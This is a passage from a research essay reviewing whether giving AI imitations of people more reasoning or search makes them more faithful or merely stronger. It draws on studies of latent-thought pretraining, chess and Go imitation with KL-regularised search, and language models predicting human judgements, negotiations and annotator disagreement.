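Some of the model's thoughts look like a person's. Before a sentence about making magnesium nitride, the model wrote out the equation for the reaction, which helped it predict that the procedure starts by heating the metal. Other thoughts are rough drafts of the next few words. Before a passage describing one half of a proof as the "trickiest for students", the model wrote a fragment about its being "the more difficult". Both kinds earn a reward, and nothing in the training requires a thought to be readable. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages to stop writing thoughts and predict the next token directly again. This saves computation, but a developer then has no written thoughts to lengthen.

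Newer methods let the model think for longer before each prediction. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons, predicts the next token and gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a graded reward: the increase in the log-probability of the true next token compared with a slightly older version of the model that doesn't think. If a thought raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, even if the model still assigns another token a higher probability. On average, this reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, the standard measure of prediction error.

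*RLP* raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0 per cent, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9. In another comparison, ordinary training used 35 times as much text to match *RLP*'s computation, but still scored 38.0 against 43.4. *RLP* also beat *Reinforcement Pre-Training* by 42.9 to 35.7 in a further test with equal computation. A limit of 2,048 tokens per thought worked much better than a very short limit, but raising it to 4,096 added almost nothing.

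These rewards can favour the wrong kind of thought for a copy of a person. Suppose that half of all reviewers reject a proposal. In half of its thoughts, the copy finds a flaw and gives rejection a probability of 0.9. In the other half, it dismisses the flaw and gives rejection a probability of 0.1. Across many thoughts, the copy rejects the proposal half the time, just as the reviewers do. But whatever a particular reviewer decided, half of the thoughts lead the copy to give that verdict a probability of only 0.1, so the average log-probability is (log 0.9 + log 0.1)/2, or −1.20. If the copy instead notes that reviewers tend to split on such proposals, and leaves the probability at 0.5, it scores log 0.5, or −0.69. Training therefore favours reasoning like someone forecasting the reviewers' verdicts, even though none of the reviewers thought that way.

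A model can avoid this penalty if it is given what the person wrote before it infers the thought. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) split mathematical web pages into chunks of about eight sentences and used GPT-4o-mini to write out the background knowledge and reasoning behind each chunk. They then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the thoughts and the text together. It scored 25.4 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7 per cent after training on the same pages alone. Training on pages that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to include reasoning gave 19.4 per cent, so keeping the thoughts separate from the text seems to help.

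Because some of this gain may come from GPT-4o-mini's greater knowledge, it matters that the small model could also improve using its own thoughts, after a start on GPT-4o-mini's. For each chunk of text X, it writes four candidate thoughts, and the program picks one at random, with each thought Z weighted by

$$w=\frac{p(Z)\,p(X\mid Z)}{q(Z\mid X)}$$

Here p(Z) is the probability of the thought before the chunk appears, p(X | Z) is the probability of the chunk given the thought, and q(Z | X) is the probability that the model generates the thought when given the chunk.

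Suppose X is a reviewer's comment that a study is too local. A thought that repeats the comment predicts it very well but was improbable beforehand, so its weight, using invented numbers, might be 0.00001 × 0.9 / 0.2 = 0.000045. The thought that the disease occurs in only one region might get 0.01 × 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.002. Choosing between these two, the program would pick the second about 98 per cent of the time.

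The model trains on the chosen thoughts and then repeats the process. Its predictions of unseen mathematical pages kept improving for four rounds, and its MATH score improved for three. On general web text, more of this training tended to make its predictions worse.

Ruan and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini's thoughts as a proxy for human ones, but its thoughts read like a textbook. For a page on a statistical technique, GPT-4o-mini explained why the data must first have a mean of zero. The page's author may have had this reason in mind or may only have been following a standard procedure. If two thoughts make the same words equally likely, predicting the words can't show which one the person had. A reviewer might write "too local" because they worried about impact, disliked the method or read the paper quickly. If these explanations make the comment equally likely, the weighting favours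 whichever is most typical according to the model, which is often the wrong one for an unusual reviewer.

### Interviewing people while they think

A researcher can ask a person to think aloud to find out what they are thinking. In *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulations of people should reproduce how they reason, instead of predicting behaviour from demographics. Much the same group then built a benchmark for this, *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025). They recruited more than 120 people and kept the data of the 54 who passed the quality checks.

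Each person filled in questionnaires on healthcare, surveillance and zoning (the rules on what people may build where). Many of the questions were about how new facts would change their view, such as how they would feel about surveillance cameras if the operator kept the footage for only two days. A chatbot also interviewed each person over 8 to 20 questions and answers, following up on the reasons that seemed most important. The chatbot's role is close to Bob's in Christiano's proposal, and people may find it harder to keep up a made-up reason under such questions.

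After reading the interview, the models had two tasks: to identify whether a given consideration, such as more reliable technology, made the person more or less supportive, and to predict the ratings the person gave after learning the new facts. A predicted rating counted as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. The table gives the percentage correct for GPT-4o with different information, along with two comparisons.

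| Source of the prediction | Current views | Views after new facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4o, the person's own answers on the topic | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o, the person's own answers on another topic | 58.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4o, someone else's answers on the topic | – | 39.3 |
| Always the most common answer | 65.8 | 58.2 |
| The person, two weeks later | 84.8 | 85.7 |

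Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at predicting people's views after new facts, at 68.6 per cent. This is well below the rate at which people agreed with themselves, though that rate comes from only 13 people. It is also only about ten points above always giving the most common answer. That comparison slightly understates the models' performance, because the most common answer was on average about twice as far from the person's rating as GPT-4o's prediction was.

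What a person said about one topic barely helped GPT-4o predict their views on another. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match each question to related remarks in the interview and don't pick up how the person reasons. This is plausible, but a close friend who knew someone's views on surveillance might also struggle to guess their views on zoning. Without a human score on the same task, we can't tell how much of the drop in performance is due to the model rather than the difficulty of the task.

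The errors matter more for a copy that is supposed to reconsider. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49 per cent of the time about whether a person's view would change, but when it correctly predicted a change, it got the direction right 89 per cent of the time. Models mostly erred by predicting no change, and showing them more of the interview did not help them predict changes. If a copy with this bias were asked to think for longer, it might spend the time defending its first answer.

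Reasoning models do not clearly do better either. GPT-5.1 with its reasoning set to high scored 67.1 per cent on views after new facts, and Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, scored 67.6 per cent. This comparison is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

HugAgent uses the interviews only as prompts and doesn't train a model on them. Training would need far more data than 54 people can supply, and participant payments alone came to over $150 for each person whose data Li and colleagues kept. The interviews are also self-reports, in which people may simplify or rationalise even while thinking aloud.

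A developer who collected enough interviews could train one copy of a model on people's answers alone and another on both the answers and the interviews, then let both reason at length before predicting how the same people respond to new facts. If the extra reasoning improved the second copy's predictions more, that copy would have learned something from the recorded thoughts about how people reconsider. To check whether it had learned how each person reconsiders, the developer could swap the interviews between people who had given the same answers and train it again. If its predictions were just as good after the swap, it would have learned only how people in general explain such answers.

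## Experiments in chess, Go and Diplomacy

Records of chess games contain millions of people's moves but, like records of grant reviews, leave out the thinking behind them. In chess, though, a program can supply some of that thinking through search, in which it looks ahead from a position, estimates who would win, and adjusts the copy's choice of move.

Games also let researchers measure fidelity and competence separately. They can measure fidelity by how often the copy's most probable move is the one the person played, and competence by how often the copy wins. Researchers can keep the copy's weights fixed and vary the amount of search, so any difference comes from the extra computation. Game records show each player's rating and how much time they had, so researchers can compare the copy with people who thought for longer.

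### Search that stays close to the player

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) first showed that search could make an imitation of a chess or Go player both stronger and more faithful. For chess they used three existing Maia models, each trained on roughly 10 million games, which imitate players rated about 1100, 1500 and 1900 on the website Lichess. Lichess ratings run from about 500 for beginners to about 3000 for the best players. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from the next two years. Each model predicts both the next move and who will win.

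The search follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not seen. It estimates the winner from there and passes the estimate back to every move on the line, then starts again. At each position s along the way, it picks the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Here Q is the average estimate for the move so far, τ is the probability the copy gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term favours moves that people often play but the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets how much the human probabilities matter. After 50 rounds, the program chooses each move with a probability equal to its share of the tries.

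The table shows results for the 1900 chess model and the Go model. In each setting, the model played 1,000 games against the same model without search, with a draw counting as half a win.

| c | Chess moves predicted (%) | Chess wins (%) | Go moves predicted (%) | Go wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2 | – | 57.8 | – |
| 10 | 53.6 | 72.2 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 54.0 | 79.5 | 58.3 | 80.5 |
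| 2 | 54.3 | 88.0 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| 1 | 53.8 | 92.2 | 58.1 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 52.4 | 94.4 | 57.1 | 96.4 |

As c falls from 10 to 2, the copy gets stronger and predicts people better. Below 2 it keeps getting stronger but predicts people less well, and at 0.5 it predicts them worse than the copy that doesn't search. Search at moderate settings also improves the match with the whole spread of human moves, not only with the most common one.

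A copy with search can win 88 per cent of its games against the plain copy and also be more like the person, because the plain copy was weaker than the person. According to Jacob and colleagues, the 1900 model plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates. Those people looked ahead before they moved, and the network has to predict the outcome of their calculations in one pass. Up to a point, then, the search replaces thinking that the players really did. It makes the copy more like the player as they were, which is different from showing what the player would have done with another hour.

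Two of the other results come closer to that question. The first is that search improved prediction more when players had more time. For the 1900 model, the improvement was 0.8 points in games where each player had three minutes, 1.7 points with ten minutes, and 2.2 points with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds a move. So a copy that searches is more like a person with time to think than a person in a hurry. But few of the games were at the slowest setting, and people who choose slow games may differ from those who choose fast ones.

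The second result is that search helped each Maia model even more when the model had to predict players rated above those it had trained on. Jacob and colleagues suggest that as people improve, their play changes in roughly the same way that a little search changes a copy's play. If that is right, search makes the copy more like a better human player, not only a better program. However, the better player in this comparison is a different person with a higher rating.

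The weight on the human probabilities is essential. Earlier researchers had added search to the Maia models with the settings of an ordinary chess engine, which made the models much worse at predicting human moves. Programs that learn Go by playing themselves play even less like people. KataGo, a leading one, predicted only 35 to 43 per cent of the professionals' moves.

### How far to move from the player

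Jacob and colleagues put the trade between strength and likeness into one formula. Let τ(a) be the probability that the person plays move a, and Q(a) the value of that move. The program looks for the new probabilities π that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

The first term is the expected value. The second is a penalty for departing from the person, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets its size. At the best π, shifting a little probability from one move to another cannot help, so Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every move. Rearranging gives

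$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

A move's new probability is proportional to its human probability times the exponential of its value divided by λ. Suppose a player chooses among three moves with these probabilities and values:

| Move | Human probability | Value | New probability, λ = 1 | New probability, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
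| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

With λ = 1, the program still plays the player's favourite move most often, and the expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.38, so it is a somewhat better version of the player. With λ = 0.2, the expected value is 0.87, but the program mostly plays a move that the person chose one time in ten and almost never plays their favourite, so it no longer imitates that player.

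The formula never chooses a move to which the copy gives zero probability. If two moves have the same value, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as the person's own, however small λ is. If their values differ, a small λ almost always overrides the player's preference between them.

Tree search approximately solves a similar problem, in which λ is c divided by the square root of the number of tries. With 49 tries, the best setting in chess (c = 2) corresponds to a λ of about 0.29, and c = 0.5 to about 0.07. With 4,900 tries and the same c, λ would be ten times smaller. So a developer who lets the copy search for longer also keeps it less close to what the person would do, unless they raise c to compensate.

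The two problems measure departure from the person differently. Tree search swaps the two sets of probabilities and uses KL(τ‖π), which heavily penalises the program for abandoning anything the person often does. In the example with λ = 0.2, this version gives the three moves probabilities of about 0.12, 0.11 and 0.77, so the player's favourite has four times its earlier probability. Jacob and colleagues found that the choice between the two measures mattered little for their purposes.

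It can matter more in training. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a chess network by self-play, using its own original policy as the anchor instead of a human one. Without an anchor, its play collapsed onto a single opening line. The version of the penalty that tree search uses preserved more of the rare winning moves than the other version.

### Diplomacy, where the opponents matter

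The best move depends much more on who the other players are in Diplomacy than in chess. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and each needs help from others to win. They all reveal their orders at the same time, so ordinary tree search doesn't work. Jacob and colleagues used the version in which players can't talk to each other.

The program piKL-Hedge samples up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from an imitation policy. It then simulates the turn over many rounds. In each round, every simulated player chooses by a rule that approaches the formula above, based on each option's average value against the other players' choices in earlier rounds. A network trained on human games estimates these values. The program then chooses its actual orders using its average strategy over all the rounds.

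The program played alone against six copies of the imitation policy, where an equal share of the score would be 14 per cent. With λ = 0.1, it scored 21 per cent and predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did. With λ = 0.001, it scored 53 per cent but predicted human orders less well. Search with no tie to human play scored about 46 per cent and predicted human orders less well than either of those versions.

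A weak tie to human play therefore made the program both stronger and more faithful to human play. This is probably because its opponents played like people, and a search that doesn't account for human habits predicts their moves poorly. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people's moves better than plain imitation did. The scores also come only from games between programs.

### Searching for as long as the player would think

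People don't spend the same effort on every move. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that searches more on moves where a person would think longer. It was trained on 91 million blitz games from Lichess, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Allie predicts the next move, the winner and how many seconds a person would think. Its predicted times followed people's real ones fairly closely (a correlation of 0.70). It searches each move in proportion to the predicted time, with an average of 50 rounds. Everything it uses, including its estimate of the winner, comes from human games.

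Search hardly changed Allie's average fidelity. Allie predicted 55.9 per cent of moves with search and 55.7 per cent without it. The benefit appeared only for players rated about 2300 or higher.

Search had a much larger effect on strength. Zhang and colleagues had 2,412 people play 7,483 games against several versions of Allie and a version of Maia. The goal was to match each opponent's level, so that both sides won about half the time. Without search, Allie's level differed from its opponents' by 127 rating points on average. A fixed amount of search for every move reduced the gap to 80, and search matched to human thinking time reduced it to 49.

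Most of the gain came against strong opponents. Against players rated 2500, Allie performed at 2136 without search, 2318 with fixed search and 2528 with matched search. Against players rated 1100, Allie was already close to their level at 1134 without search, and matched search raised it to 1196. A copy of a weak player should reproduce the player's mistakes, and search removes some of them.

Fixed and matched search predicted moves equally well, at 55.9 per cent. So the evidence that it helps to think when a person would think comes from playing strength, not from closer agreement with people's moves. Matching someone's rating is also only a loose way of imitating them, since two players can win equally often and play quite differently.

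### Which players search helps to predict

Newer imitation models predict the average player's moves better than Allie does with search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a network less than a quarter of Allie's size that does no search. It predicted 57.1 per cent of moves on the same test positions. Some of the benefit of adding search to earlier models may therefore have come from making up for weak imitation, since a better network can learn more of the results of human calculation directly from the moves.

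Search still greatly improves predictions of the very best players' moves. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) adds search to a smaller version of Maia-3 without changing the model itself. In each position, the chess engine Stockfish scores the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most probable, and a small network uses those scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. The network is trained on moves that people played, so it learns when to use Stockfish's scores and when to ignore them. This reduced the prediction error by 4 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 12 per cent for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 22 per cent for those rated above 3000. In the top group, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 61 to 68 per cent.

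Training on games by elite players could have caused some of this. To check, Carlson trained the same network twice on one smaller dataset, once with Stockfish's scores and once without. The scores alone reduced the error by 2.3, 5.1 and 9.6 per cent in the three groups, while the version without them barely improved on Maia-3.

Between 2500 and 2800, the full model's gains were below 1 per cent, but Stockfish had scored hardly any of these players' blitz positions, which make up most of the data at that level. The small gains are therefore weak evidence that search doesn't help to predict these players, and the experiment can't show where between 2300 and 2800 search starts to help a model as good as Maia-3.

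Cheating is another concern. Most of the raw data above 3000 came from declared chess programs or accounts that Lichess had flagged. Carlson removed these, which left 105 players in the top test group, but anyone who used an engine without being caught would also agree with Stockfish unusually often. His experiment in Go makes cheating less likely to explain the whole effect. Search did not help predict amateurs, but it reduced the error by 1.8 per cent for professionals in 2014 and 2015, before they could study with superhuman programs, and by 2.2 per cent for professionals in 2025.

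Stockfish's scores improved chess predictions on average, but they made some predictions worse. For players rated 2800 or higher, the scores helped a great deal in the half of positions where the player chose the engine's top-ranked move, but made predictions about 4 per cent worse in the other half. Some loss is unavoidable, because raising the probability of the engine's top move lowers the total probability of the others. But those other moves are where a strong player differs from an engine, so they should matter most to a developer who wants to copy a particular player.

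Together, the experiments suggest that search helps more in predicting people who calculate well themselves. With the old Maia models, it added 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. Someone rated 1100 may look two moves ahead and miss a simple threat. Search can detect that threat and favour moves that avoid it, so extra computation can make the prediction worse.

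A copy can also produce slower judgement without any search. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that is given the last 20 moves, the players' ratings and the time on the clock. Its move predictions were 5.2 points more accurate than those of a model given only the position, and they were better at all eleven rating levels. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), a model that uses the clock beat Maia-3 by 1.3 points overall and by 4.9 points when players were very short of time. Maia-3 had not been trained on such hurried positions, but most of the 4.9-point gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the time information, which shows that the newer model does use the clock.

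A developer could give such a model a position that a player reached with ten seconds left, set the clock to ten minutes, and ask for a move. The answer would draw on what people do when they have time, without any influence from an engine. A funder that recorded how long each reviewer spent could do something similar. However, the method is limited to the longest thinking times in the data. It could also give wrong answers if hurried and unhurried people tend to face different positions.

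### The value that the rules supply

All of these searches depend on an estimate of who will win, and the rules define winning. A player who mistakes a bad move for a good one will still lose more often. The value in the formula is therefore separate from the player's opinion, and search can use it to correct the player.

Even in chess, the formula leaves out a player's style. Carlson gave his model a short description of each player's style, learned from their games. This improved prediction at every level and helped most for the weakest players, who have the widest choice of moves that look reasonable to them. A player who loves sharp attacks may accept slightly worse chances to get one. With a small λ, the formula would replace the attack with a move that has better chances.

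Most questions of judgement have no such value. A developer might instead use the logarithm of the copy's own probability for each verdict. The formula then gives τ(a) to the power 1 + 1/λ. This is the sharpening described earlier, which only makes the copy surer of what it already tended to think.

The developer could instead take the value from someone else, such as the foundation's interview panel. Suppose the copy of a reviewer would reject a proposal 70 per cent of the time because it is too local, and, based on the panel's record, funding it has a value of 1 and rejecting it has a value of 0. With λ = 1 the copy approves the proposal 54 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.2 it approves it 98 per cent of the time. If a chess player's copy changed this much, the player could check whether it won more games, but the reviewer would learn only that the panel disagrees with them.

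## Experiments on predicting what people answer and choose

Pollsters and psychologists have recorded people's answers to many questions that, like the reviewer's, rules don't settle. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions with and without reasoning, and see which answers are closer to the ones people gave. Most of these experiments have used chat models or reward-trained reasoning models, so they show how reasoning affects fidelity in models that are no longer pure imitators.

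### Judging a game before playing it

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 121 two-player games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. More than 450 people judged the games before playing them, with about 20 people answering each question about each game. One question was how the game would turn out, which gives an expected payoff between −1 (one side is sure to win) and 1 (the other side is). Another was how much fun it would be. The models got the same instructions as the people and answered each question 20 times.

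For 78 of the games, Collins and colleagues could also estimate the payoff under perfect play. The table shows how well different judges' average payoff estimates matched it, measured by R², where 1 is a perfect match.

| Judge | Match with perfect play (R²) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering at once | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, with a chain of thought | 0.38 |
| o1 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.62 |
| o3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 |

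The ordinary chat models matched people's judgements more closely when they used a chain of thought, and the reasoning models matched them more closely still. The closest model came near the level of agreement between two halves of the participants (an R² of 0.82). GPT-5 was nearer to perfect play than o3 but matched people less well.

For example, suppose the first player can force a win through a sequence that novices don't notice. The novices think the first player has a slight advantage and estimate the payoff at 0.3. A model that can't work anything out might answer 0, one that simulates a few ordinary games might answer 0.3, and one that finds the forced win answers 1. More computation therefore moves the model's estimate first to the novices' answer and then past it. Collins and colleagues also compared the models with programs that play the games out. The judgements of o3 resembled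 those of a program that plays like a novice, while GPT-5's were closer to those of a program that searches more deeply. A similar turning point occurred in chess when search got too much weight relative to the human probabilities.

Whether GPT-5's answer is an improvement depends on what the question means. If it is about how the game would go between two ordinary players, 0.3 may be correct and 1 is the answer to a different question. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that a payoff depends on what counts as reasonable play. They got o3 to answer more like a perfect player by instructing it to, but found it harder to make GPT-5 answer like a novice.

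These models differ in many ways besides how long they reason, so the turning point can't be attributed to test-time compute alone. Collins and colleagues found no strong relationship between the number of tokens a model spent on a game and how far its answer was from people's. The best evidence on the effect of reasoning itself comes from running the same chat model with and without a chain of thought, and the chain of thought helped.

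Reasoning also improved the models' predictions of how much fun people expected, but more advanced models weren't consistently better. Although fun is the vaguer question, the reasoning models generally used far fewer tokens on it. People also disagreed about fun, and for one game their ratings formed two separate groups. GPT-5 reproduced this split, but most of the other models did not.

### Solving a negotiation or sampling one

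A model can be wrong about how people negotiate by being too consistent. *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation* (Andric, 2026) distinguishes a solver, which looks for the best action, from a sampler, which should reproduce the range of things people might do. If seven in ten reviewers would reject a grant proposal, a sampler would reject it seven times in ten, while a solver would try to find the right verdict.

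Andric had language models play all the parties in three negotiations, two about limits on financial trading and one about emergency cuts to electricity supply. On each turn a party could support, oppose, concede, make a counter-offer or leave. If the parties had not agreed by the end, an authority decided for them.

The agents negotiated under three conditions. In the first, they had no private notes. In the second, they kept a short ledger of both sides' concessions, the current state, their assessment of the opponent and the open issues. In the third, they used the model's native reasoning, which is the long reasoning built in by its developer. The table shows how many of 45 runs, 15 per negotiation, ended in a compromise or consensus.

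| Model | No notes | Short ledger | Native reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 43 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 32 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

All 45 GPT-5.2 runs with native reasoning ended in an authority's decision, and so did all 45 runs without any reasoning. Reasoning therefore had no compromises to remove, and it was the ledger that changed the outcome. Andric nevertheless takes the result with native reasoning as evidence that strong reasoning turns a simulator into a solver.

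A further test on one of the trading negotiations comes closer to supporting Andric's claim. GPT-5.2 reached a compromise in 5 of 15 runs with the ledger alone, and in none of 15 with both the ledger and native reasoning. This is some evidence that native reasoning cancels the ledger's effect. However, the difference is only five runs, and Andric's program recorded a parse success rate of zero when the two were combined, so problems with the output format may have contributed to the difference.

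Native reasoning didn't always make the agents more rigid either. Andric measures the variety of moves within a run by their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

where p(a) is the share of moves of type a. An agent that only makes counter-offers scores 0, and one that divides its moves equally between counter-offers and concessions scores 1. In the electricity negotiation, DeepSeek's entropy averaged 0.28 without notes and 1.48 with native reasoning. The share of runs in which an agent first resisted and later softened rose from 20 to 93 per cent. All the runs still ended in an authority's decision.

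The larger problem is that Andric compares the models with one another and not with human negotiators. In the first trading negotiation, Gemini compromised in all 15 runs with the ledger and never compromised without it. If real negotiators in that position compromise half the time, both versions are equally far from them. Agents using the ledger must also track concessions, which may encourage them to make concessions, as Andric acknowledges. He varied the ledger's wording and found that a more permissive version still produced compromises, while a very compact one led to an authority's decision in nine runs out of ten. Raising the randomness of the model's sampling did not change the outcomes, so the ledger does more than add noise.

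### What training changes before any reasoning

Data from real negotiations show that training can make a model worse at predicting people's choices even when it writes no reasoning. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version that the same developer had trained further as an assistant. The researchers showed both models the record of a game up to the point where a person had to choose, and read off the probability that each model gave to the possible choices. They then measured how well these probabilities correlated with 10,050 decisions people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated two-choice games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

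The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons. The advantage held across ten prompt wordings, including one that asked what a human would do and one that told the model to be selfish. Across all ten, the base models predicted better in 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

The result reversed when people had no history to respond to. The assistants predicted better by about four to one in games that people played only once, and by about two to one in choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that assistant training moves a model's predictions towards what people should do according to game theory. Game theory predicted people's choices fairly well in the one-shot games (a correlation of 0.62). It predicts them less well after several rounds, because people start to retaliate, return favours and bluff.

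This matters for a copy of a reviewer because reviewers also have histories. A reviewer who regrets supporting a weak local study last year may be harsher on the next local study. An assistant would tend to leave this effect out, and it is not obvious how longer reasoning that starts from the assistant's view of the case would restore it.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the same question in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of text transcripts from psychological experiments, containing almost 26 million responses by 208,021 people. Each transcript includes the instructions and everything the participant saw and did. They scored a model by the probability it gave to each recorded response, as in the standard training objective for language models.

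Assistants did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, so these gaps are slight, but they have grown. For the instruction-trained models in the Qwen family, the gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept improving.

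Binz and colleagues checked whether training had only made the assistants overconfident, and found that it had also changed which answers they favoured. The assistants' top-ranked answers matched people's actual answers less often than before. Overconfidence alone would not have caused this, because it leaves the top-ranked answer the same.

Their methods mention no written reasoning before the responses. The loss of 0.14 therefore comes from training a model to reason, and does not measure the effect of the reasoning itself. But further training does not always reduce fidelity. Centaur, a language model trained on an earlier collection of experiments, predicted people better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not been trained on. A developer who wants a model to imitate a reviewer could likewise train it on reviewers' decisions before giving it more time to think.

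Describing the person was much less effective. Adding a participant's age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers to the prompt changed the predictions by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. A prompt such as "you are a 52-year-old cardiologist from Spain" may therefore do little to make a model judge like one particular cardiologist.

### Predicting how far people disagree

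A copy of a group of reviewers should also predict when they would disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on labels that several people had given to the same short texts. The labels recorded whether a post was hate speech, whether it expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and which of two chatbot replies was more helpful.

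The study compared chat models that answered immediately, the same chat models with a chain of thought, and reward-trained reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series built on the same base models. It tested each kind at five model sizes, with and without a few worked examples in the prompt, and with two ways of getting a prediction, for 60 set-ups in total. Asking the model directly what share of people would choose a label predicted disagreement better than sampling ten answers and counting them, but sampling was better at predicting the majority's label.

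The differences were clearest on 200 texts per dataset on which people disagreed strongly. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted share and the real one when the prompt contained no examples. Each figure is an average across five model sizes.

| Labels | Chat model, at once | Chat model, chain of thought | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful reply | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
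| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

A chain of thought helped the chat models on all five datasets. The reward-trained models did worse than chat models that reasoned, but in four cases out of five they did better than chat models that answered at once. With worked examples in the prompt, the reward-trained models did worst of the three on average. They beat the chat models in only 18 per cent of 50 matched comparisons on these texts.

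Guessing 50 per cent every time would beat every average in the table. Ni and colleagues chose texts on which between a third and a half of people held the minority view, so that guess could never be wrong by more than 16.7 points. The test therefore favours middling answers, and a chain of thought may have helped partly by making the chat models' answers less extreme. On 1,000 texts chosen at random from each dataset, where people often agreed, the reward-trained models were closer to the real shares in 62 per cent of comparisons. So the harm from reward training is specific to contested cases, although those are where a funder would most want to know how its reviewers would split.

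Ni and colleagues read 40 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek's chat model V3 had disagreed. In 85 per cent of cases, the reasoning model's response focused on the labelling guidelines and treated them as something everyone would apply in the same objective way. The chat model's responses took into account how people from different backgrounds might react. Training on problems with one correct answer could plausibly produce the reasoning model's approach. If so, more computation would help only if the model used it differently. Ni and colleagues also forced the reasoning models to continue reasoning, using the technique that had raised s1's mathematics score, but this rarely produced a statistically significant improvement.

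### The top answer and the spread around it

One explanation for these results is that a model uses its chain of thought to choose the top answer without working out how the others should rank. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect on the top answer from the effect on the ranking of the others. It used ChaosNLI, a set of questions about what follows from a short text, each answered by 100 people. For instance, if the text says that a man on a stage is holding a guitar, some people will say it follows that he is performing, and others will say he may or may not be.

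The researchers compared the probabilities that seven reasoning models gave to the answers before and after reasoning. They measured the distance from people's answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Reasoning reduced the distance in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, a Qwen model's distance fell from 0.093 to 0.080 even though it picked the accepted answer less often (in 64 per cent of cases, down from 69).

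Reasoning therefore brought these models closer to the spread of human answers, whereas Ni and colleagues got poor results from reward-trained models. These findings may not conflict, because Ni and colleagues compared reward-trained models with chat models, while Chen and colleagues compared each reasoning model's answers with and without reasoning. A model that could always reason first during training may do badly when it has to answer at once, which would make the improvement from reasoning look larger.

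Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning that the others had written. If the reasoning text determines the answer, every model should reach the same result after reading the same text. This was almost true of the models' most probable answers. On one dataset, the choice of text accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. But it accounted for only 8.7 per cent of the variation in how far the models' spread of answers was from people's, while the model reading the text accounted for 83.3 per cent. On the other two datasets, the model accounted for less of this variation, 68 and 77 per cent, but still much more than the text did.

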